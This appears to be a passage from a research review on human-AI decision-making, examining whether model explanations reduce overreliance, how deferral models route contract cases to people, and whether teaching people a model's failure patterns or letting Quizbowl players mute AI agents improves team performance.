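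Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, provide more direct evidence from experiments with mazes. In some conditions, explanations reduced overreliance, which they attribute to people weighing the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. She contrasts this with an earlier reading-comprehension experiment, in which examining the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the reading, and people accepted the AI's answer without checking.

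Contracts fall between mazes and product reviews in how easily people can use an explanation to check a prediction. If the model predicts that a statement contradicts the agreement and highlights the contradicting clause, the participant can check the prediction by reading that clause. But if the model predicts that the agreement doesn't mention the subject, no highlighted passage can prove it. About a third of the cases in the study had that label. Fok and Weld point out the same asymmetry in mazes, where one blocked path doesn't prove that there is no way out.

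Input×Gradient also scores tokens one at a time, with no built-in way to identify the clause that answers the question, and participants could already find many relevant passages with a keyword search. The training examples seem even less useful for checking an answer, since a label on another contract doesn't show what this one says. By Fok and Weld's theory, neither explanation was likely to help. The study tested only these two explanations, with one model on one task, so its result isn't evidence against an explanation that quotes the decisive clause.

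### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

An AI system can improve people's decisions without the team reaching complementary performance. Suppose the model is right on a share m of cases, and people answer correctly on a share a of those cases and a share r of the cases where the model is wrong. The team's accuracy is then m × a + (1 − m) × r. This exceeds the model's accuracy only if (1 − m) × r is greater than m × (1 − a), so people must correct more errors than they introduce.

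In the highlights condition, the model's accuracy (m) was about 0.88, and people were right on 87% of its correct predictions (a = 0.87). To outperform the model, they would have had to decide correctly in more than 95% of the cases it got wrong, but they did so in 14.8%. At that rate of catching errors, they would have had to go wrong on less than about 2% of the model's correct predictions, but they went wrong on 13%. The study clearly shows that people using the model failed to reach complementary performance, but it can't show whether they did better than they would have alone.

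A much larger body of evidence suggests that both outcomes are typical. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. A 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23.

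Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI assistance improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily contradict the contract study. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it doesn't isolate what the explanation added to the prediction. They also don't report a similar link between explanations and outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. People could have improved more simply by following an AI that was better than they were.

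An experiment that gives people the same recommendations with and without explanations can come closer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Their 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to the D^3 Institute at Harvard) screened 48 proposals from a social-impact competition run by MIT Solve. Some worked without AI, some saw recommendations from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons.

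Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons increased compliance further but didn't improve decisions compared with recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators complied more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria, so they may have taken a coherent explanation as a sign that the recommendation was correct.

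Accounts of the experiment differ on whether recommendations with explanations were better than no AI. In the 2025 conference paper, both AI groups outperformed people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. In that account, people who saw reasons made fewer "productive overrides", in which an evaluator rightly rejects a bad recommendation, and turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. In both accounts, adding reasons to the recommendations made people follow them more often but did not improve the quality of their decisions.

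Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found much the same in a different experiment. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding an explanation written by a language model didn't meaningfully change accuracy, and people relied more on predictions whether they were right or wrong. These explanations are fluent text that may not describe how the model reached its answer, so the results don't transfer directly to highlights. Still, the experiment found a clearer version of the small and uncertain shift in the contract study.

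In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, teams in which people and AI divided the work improved more over people alone (p = 0.005) and did better relative to the stronger partner (p = 0.031) than other teams did. These comparisons are also exploratory, and they mostly concern splitting a task into parts. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tried a different division in their second study, in which the model would handle most contracts and people would see only the ones it was likely to get wrong.

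## Choosing which cases go to the person and which to the model (2024 to 2025)

Researchers call this division of work deferral. It needs a second model, the deferral model, which takes each case and the predictor's answer as input and decides whether to pass the case to a person. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues thought explanations could help the deferral model recognize bad predictions and help the person who receives a case avoid repeating the predictor's mistake.

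### Finding the predictor's errors

The group tested Llama-2-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as deferral models on ContractNLI. They fine-tuned the first two on examples of right and wrong predictions, and gave GPT-4o either no examples or 30. Each model received the contract, the statement and Flan-T5-3B's prediction. In some runs it also received the input highlights, as tags around the top 5% of words.

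The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did best, catching 30% of the errors. But a deferral model can catch more errors just by flagging more cases, so the number of correct predictions it flags matters too. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages, which fit a test set of 320 predictions with 40 errors.

| Deferral model | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 30% (12 of 40) | 30% (84 of 280) |
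| GPT-4o, 30 examples | 17.5% (7 of 40) | 10.7% (30 of 280) |
| GPT-4o, 30 examples and highlights | 15% (6 of 40) | 10% (28 of 280) |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 10% (4 of 40) | 10% (28 of 280) |

GPT-3.5 flagged right and wrong predictions at the same rate, so it did no better than picking 30% of the cases at random. GPT-4o with examples may have done slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

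Adding highlights lowered the share of errors caught from 17.5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 10% to 5% for Llama-2, a difference of one error and two errors, respectively. These results don't suggest that highlights help a deferral model, but the experiment is too small to show that they hurt.

### Giving people only the model's mistakes

The group had no working deferral model, so it simulated a perfect one by giving people only cases that Flan-T5-3B had got wrong. Of the 43 participants, 23 saw highlights and 20 saw influential training examples. Each was given two statements to judge, but some ran out of time, so the group collected 73 judgments. It warned participants that the AI had most likely mislabelled these cases. Every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations improved their answers.

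Participants rated the effect of the explanations on their decisions at 2.56, between "slightly" and "moderately". They also described that effect for 55 of the statements. In about half of these comments, they said the explanation had pointed them to relevant text, even though the model's prediction was supposedly wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues infer that the model often finds the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Another possibility is that the explanation points to the relevant clause simply because that clause shares words with the statement. The group suggests testing this by highlighting the shared words without using the model.

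The participants' F1 score was 34.2, which corresponds to 25 correct answers out of 73. This is strangely low, because the warning effectively ruled out one of the three possible labels, the one the model had chosen. Someone who believed the warning and guessed between the other two would have been right half the time.

This seems to be partly because some reference labels were wrong. Five participants objected to the feedback, so one of the researchers reread 29 of the cases and changed the label in 11. With the new labels, participants' F1 on those 29 cases rose from 34.9 to 79.4, and the model's from 0 to 27.3.

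In one case, the statement was that the recipient may keep some confidential information after returning the rest. The reference label was "not mentioned", but the contract lets either party demand everything back, along with written assurance that the other has not knowingly kept any copies. The model, the participant and the researcher all answered "contradicts".

This check probably overstates how bad the labels are. The researcher had read the participants' reasoning and changed a label only when a participant's answer seemed right and the reference label wrong, so the changes could only raise participants' scores. A fairer check would also include cases that the model supposedly got right, and the person relabeling the cases would not see any answers.

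Still, bad labels are a serious problem for measuring overreliance. In the case above, a participant who accepted the model's answer would count as overrelying, although the answer was apparently right. Bad labels are concentrated among the model's apparent errors, because a good model's answers will often differ from them. If 3% of the 2,091 test labels were wrong and the model answered all of those items correctly, those items would make up 63 of its 237 apparent errors, or more than a quarter. The first contract study measured overreliance on about 27 apparent errors per condition, so a few bad labels could have changed its rates substantially.

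### The projection of 92.6%

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues then estimated how well a team could do with perfect deferral. The model would handle the 88.7% of cases it gets right, and experts would take the other 11.3% and score as they did in the second study:

88.7% + 11.3% × 34.2% = 92.6%

At the 212 seconds per statement measured in the first study, the experts would need 14 hours for the deferred cases, compared with 123 hours for the whole test set.

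The formula adds an accuracy to an F1 score, but this doesn't affect the result because the 34.2 is a micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every case gets exactly one label. The assumption of perfect deferral matters much more. If the deferral model caught only 30% of the errors and never flagged a correct prediction, the same arithmetic would give 88.7% + 0.3 × 11.3% × 34.2%, or about 89.9%. That figure, which isn't in the paper, is barely better than the model alone.

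Even 89.8% is too optimistic, because the deferral model that caught 30% of the errors also flagged 30% of the correct predictions. Suppose experts got 87% of those correctly predicted cases right, as people in the first study's highlights condition did when the model was right. The team's accuracy would fall to about 86.4%, below the model's own, and the experts would spend 37 hours on the flagged cases. The warning that the AI was probably wrong would also be false for seven of every eight cases they received.

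Perfect deferral would send people only the cases the model gets wrong, so guessing at random between the two labels the model didn't choose would be right half the time and bring the projected total to 94.3%. The experts add less than random guessing would. I take this as a further sign that their 34.2% is a poor measure of how well lawyers would handle difficult contracts. The case for deferral depends on whether a deferral model can be built, and on better evidence of what people do with the cases it sends them.

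### Have newer models become better at flagging errors?

Results from 2026 are mixed and depend on how researchers obtain the confidence estimate. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that confidence derived from a model's output probabilities correlates strongly with accuracy. But on ContractNLI, Baratov and colleagues found this signal reliable across all three labels in only a few models.

Asking the model to state its confidence works for some models and tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models this way and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a random baseline on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome.

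Deferral doesn't strictly need calibrated probabilities, because it only has to rank the cases so that likely errors come first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It forecast its chance on each, then attempted 87 of them. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, so a problem it solved had a higher forecast than one it failed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful on very hard problems, though far from the perfect deferral in the projection.

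A model can also be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify a young author from writing samples. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers, so sending the low-confidence answers to a person would have sent the wrong cases. Anyone who wants to use deferral on contracts would have to test whether the model's confidence tracks its accuracy on contracts.

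### Teaching people where a model fails

A person can also do the sorting by judging, before asking a model a question, whether it is likely to answer correctly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to teach this skill in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm, IntegrAI, looks for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by changing whether they rely on the AI. A language model describes each group and revises the description using counterexamples. People then practise on an example from each group, learn whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule for that group.

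| Accuracy | Traffic lights in blurred photographs | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after teaching | 82.6% | 74.4% |

Teaching helped with the traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but not with MMLU. With about 50 people per condition, the MMLU result doesn't rule out a gain of about four points. Everyone who used the AI had seen a card with its accuracy on different kinds of questions, so the results show only what the lessons added to the card.

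The 2024 Utah review counts this study among the four in which explanations didn't help. But everyone who had the AI's help on MMLU also saw its written reasons, so the study tested the teaching, not the explanations. The review also names the model as Flan-T5, which Mozannar and colleagues used in their computational tests, but the participants worked with GPT-3.5.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out to explain the MMLU result. Marasović is the paper's last author. They divide the approach into four stages:

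1. Choose a dataset and a model, and separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.
2. Automatically generate failure patterns, which are descriptions of the kinds of question on which the model errs often.
3. Turn the patterns into guidelines, such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable", and teach them.
4. Test whether the teaching worked.

A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for enough of the model's errors and the model fails often enough on questions that fit it. Stringham and colleagues call the share of all errors that fit the pattern its coverage. Its error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers among the questions that fit. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, 24 of them on a set of 60 linear equations. The coverage of the linear equation pattern is 24/200, or 12%. The model answered the other 36 equations correctly,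 so the error ratio is 24/36, or 0.67.

The group looked for teachable patterns by checking whether existing labels, such as school subjects, picked out groups of questions with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means that the model is wrong at least a third of the time. On MMLU's health questions, two subjects met this threshold for GPT-3.5, covering 36.7% of its errors. All of the mathematics subjects met it, so the useful advice may simply be not to use GPT-3.5 for mathematics. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five skills met it for GPT-3.5, but only one did for GPT-4o, the better model, covering 11.2% of its errors.

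Whether people should use a model with an error ratio of 0.5 also depends on how well they do alone. In the example with linear equations, the model is right 60% of the time. Someone who solves 80% of such equations should do them alone, but someone who solves 50% would do better to accept the model's answers. IntegrAI was designed to compare people with the AI, while coverage and the error ratio describe only the AI. People alone got 52.8% on MMLU, so many of them could have learned exactly where GPT-3.5 was weak and still not have done better by answering those questions themselves.

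### Can software find the patterns?

Stringham and colleagues next tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the known patterns. The simplest was to give GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and ask what they had in common. A second contrasted wrong answers with right ones. IntegrAI and a topology-based method first grouped similar questions, then described each group. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well the best generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings of the simplest method agreed closely with a person's.

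Across seven combinations of dataset and model, the simplest method averaged about 3.6 and IntegrAI about 2.9. The researchers found that descriptions scoring 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, while those scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead. For abstract algebra, a description scoring 4 mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups, while one scoring 3 mentioned only complex mathematical problem-solving. The simplest method reached an average of 4 in just one of the seven combinations, so the paper's statement that it "nearly recovers the patterns accurately" seems generous. The score also doesn't fall when a method describes weaknesses that don't exist.

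Poor descriptions may help explain why the earlier teaching failed on MMLU, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic-light lessons came from the same algorithm and worked.

### Teaching with a different measure of success

The group's other explanation was that Mozannar and colleagues had measured the wrong thing. A person may know that the model will probably fail and still use its answer for lack of a better one. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people whether they would use the AI for a question, without having them answer it.

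Twenty participants judged 20 MMLU questions, learned the patterns from the 2023 study, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen improved (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large (Cohen's d = 0.88). Participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained 20 points on average, compared with 11 for the others.

The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on "global facts" but fell in four subjects: anatomy, statistics, machine learning and moral scenarios. On moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. Participants had learned in the lessons that the model was good at sociology, and they probably applied this to moral questions too. They predicted that the model would fail on that subject 16 times before the lessons and 3 times afterwards. A vague guideline can evidently make people more confident in a model on subjects where it is weak.

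No control group judged the questions twice without lessons, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in NLP and their friends, recruited after a pilot with online workers went badly. They may have tried harder than strangers would, or guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

A bigger doubt is that the scoring may measure how well people learned the guidelines rather than how well they could predict the model's actual errors. According to a caption in the paper, participants were evaluated on whether they chose the correct options "based on the onboarding", meaning the lessons. The group also added five questions that fit none of the guidelines, for which the right response was apparently "uncertain". Accuracy on these rose from 0% to 63%, which is unsurprising, since nobody could know before the lessons which questions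 the guidelines would leave out. If these five were among the 20, that change alone would raise the average score by about 16 points, roughly the size of the whole gain.

The study shows that people can learn and apply such guidelines. This is consistent with the earlier result, since lessons can improve people's predictions about the model without improving their answers. The study doesn't show that overreliance fell, because participants never saw a prediction they could accept or reject. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how to help someone who knows not to use the model but can't do the task alone.

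MMLU also fits poorly with the group's own 2024 criteria, which require a real application. Deciding whether to ask a chatbot something is a realistic skill even if the exam questions aren't realistic, and using the same questions allowed a direct comparison with the 2023 study. But participants lost nothing by choosing badly, and GPT-3.5 was long out of date by December 2025. A test on contracts, with a current model and people who then have to give an answer, would come closer to meeting the criteria.

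### Learning when to delegate during a game

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied delegation in two Quizbowl tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents chosen from a pool of 16. On some questions an agent could answer on its own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Players could "mute" an agent for the rest of the game, so they had to judge its reliability before seeing its next answer.

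Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. Together, the teams gained an estimated 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect muting. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the agent had already lost points. These estimates involve some guesswork, because nobody can know whether a person would have answered correctly after a muted agent stayed silent.

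On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have given 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementary performance, unlike the people in the first contract study. When the two agents disagreed, the share of cases in which the teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Confidence scores helped them little with this, since decisions based on the scores were right only 52.3% of the time.

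Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. Gor and colleagues didn't vary the explanations experimentally, so the agents that cited clues may simply have been better. But the finding fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can check them. A Quizbowl player can do this by comparing the cited clue with what they know.

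The players had no lessons about the agents and learned by watching them succeed and fail. Quizbowl suits this kind of learning unusually well, because players find out the right answer within moments and the question writers had targeted known weaknesses of AI. A lawyer who accepts a wrong reading of a contract may not find out for years, if ever, so contract reviewers would have far less chance to learn this way.
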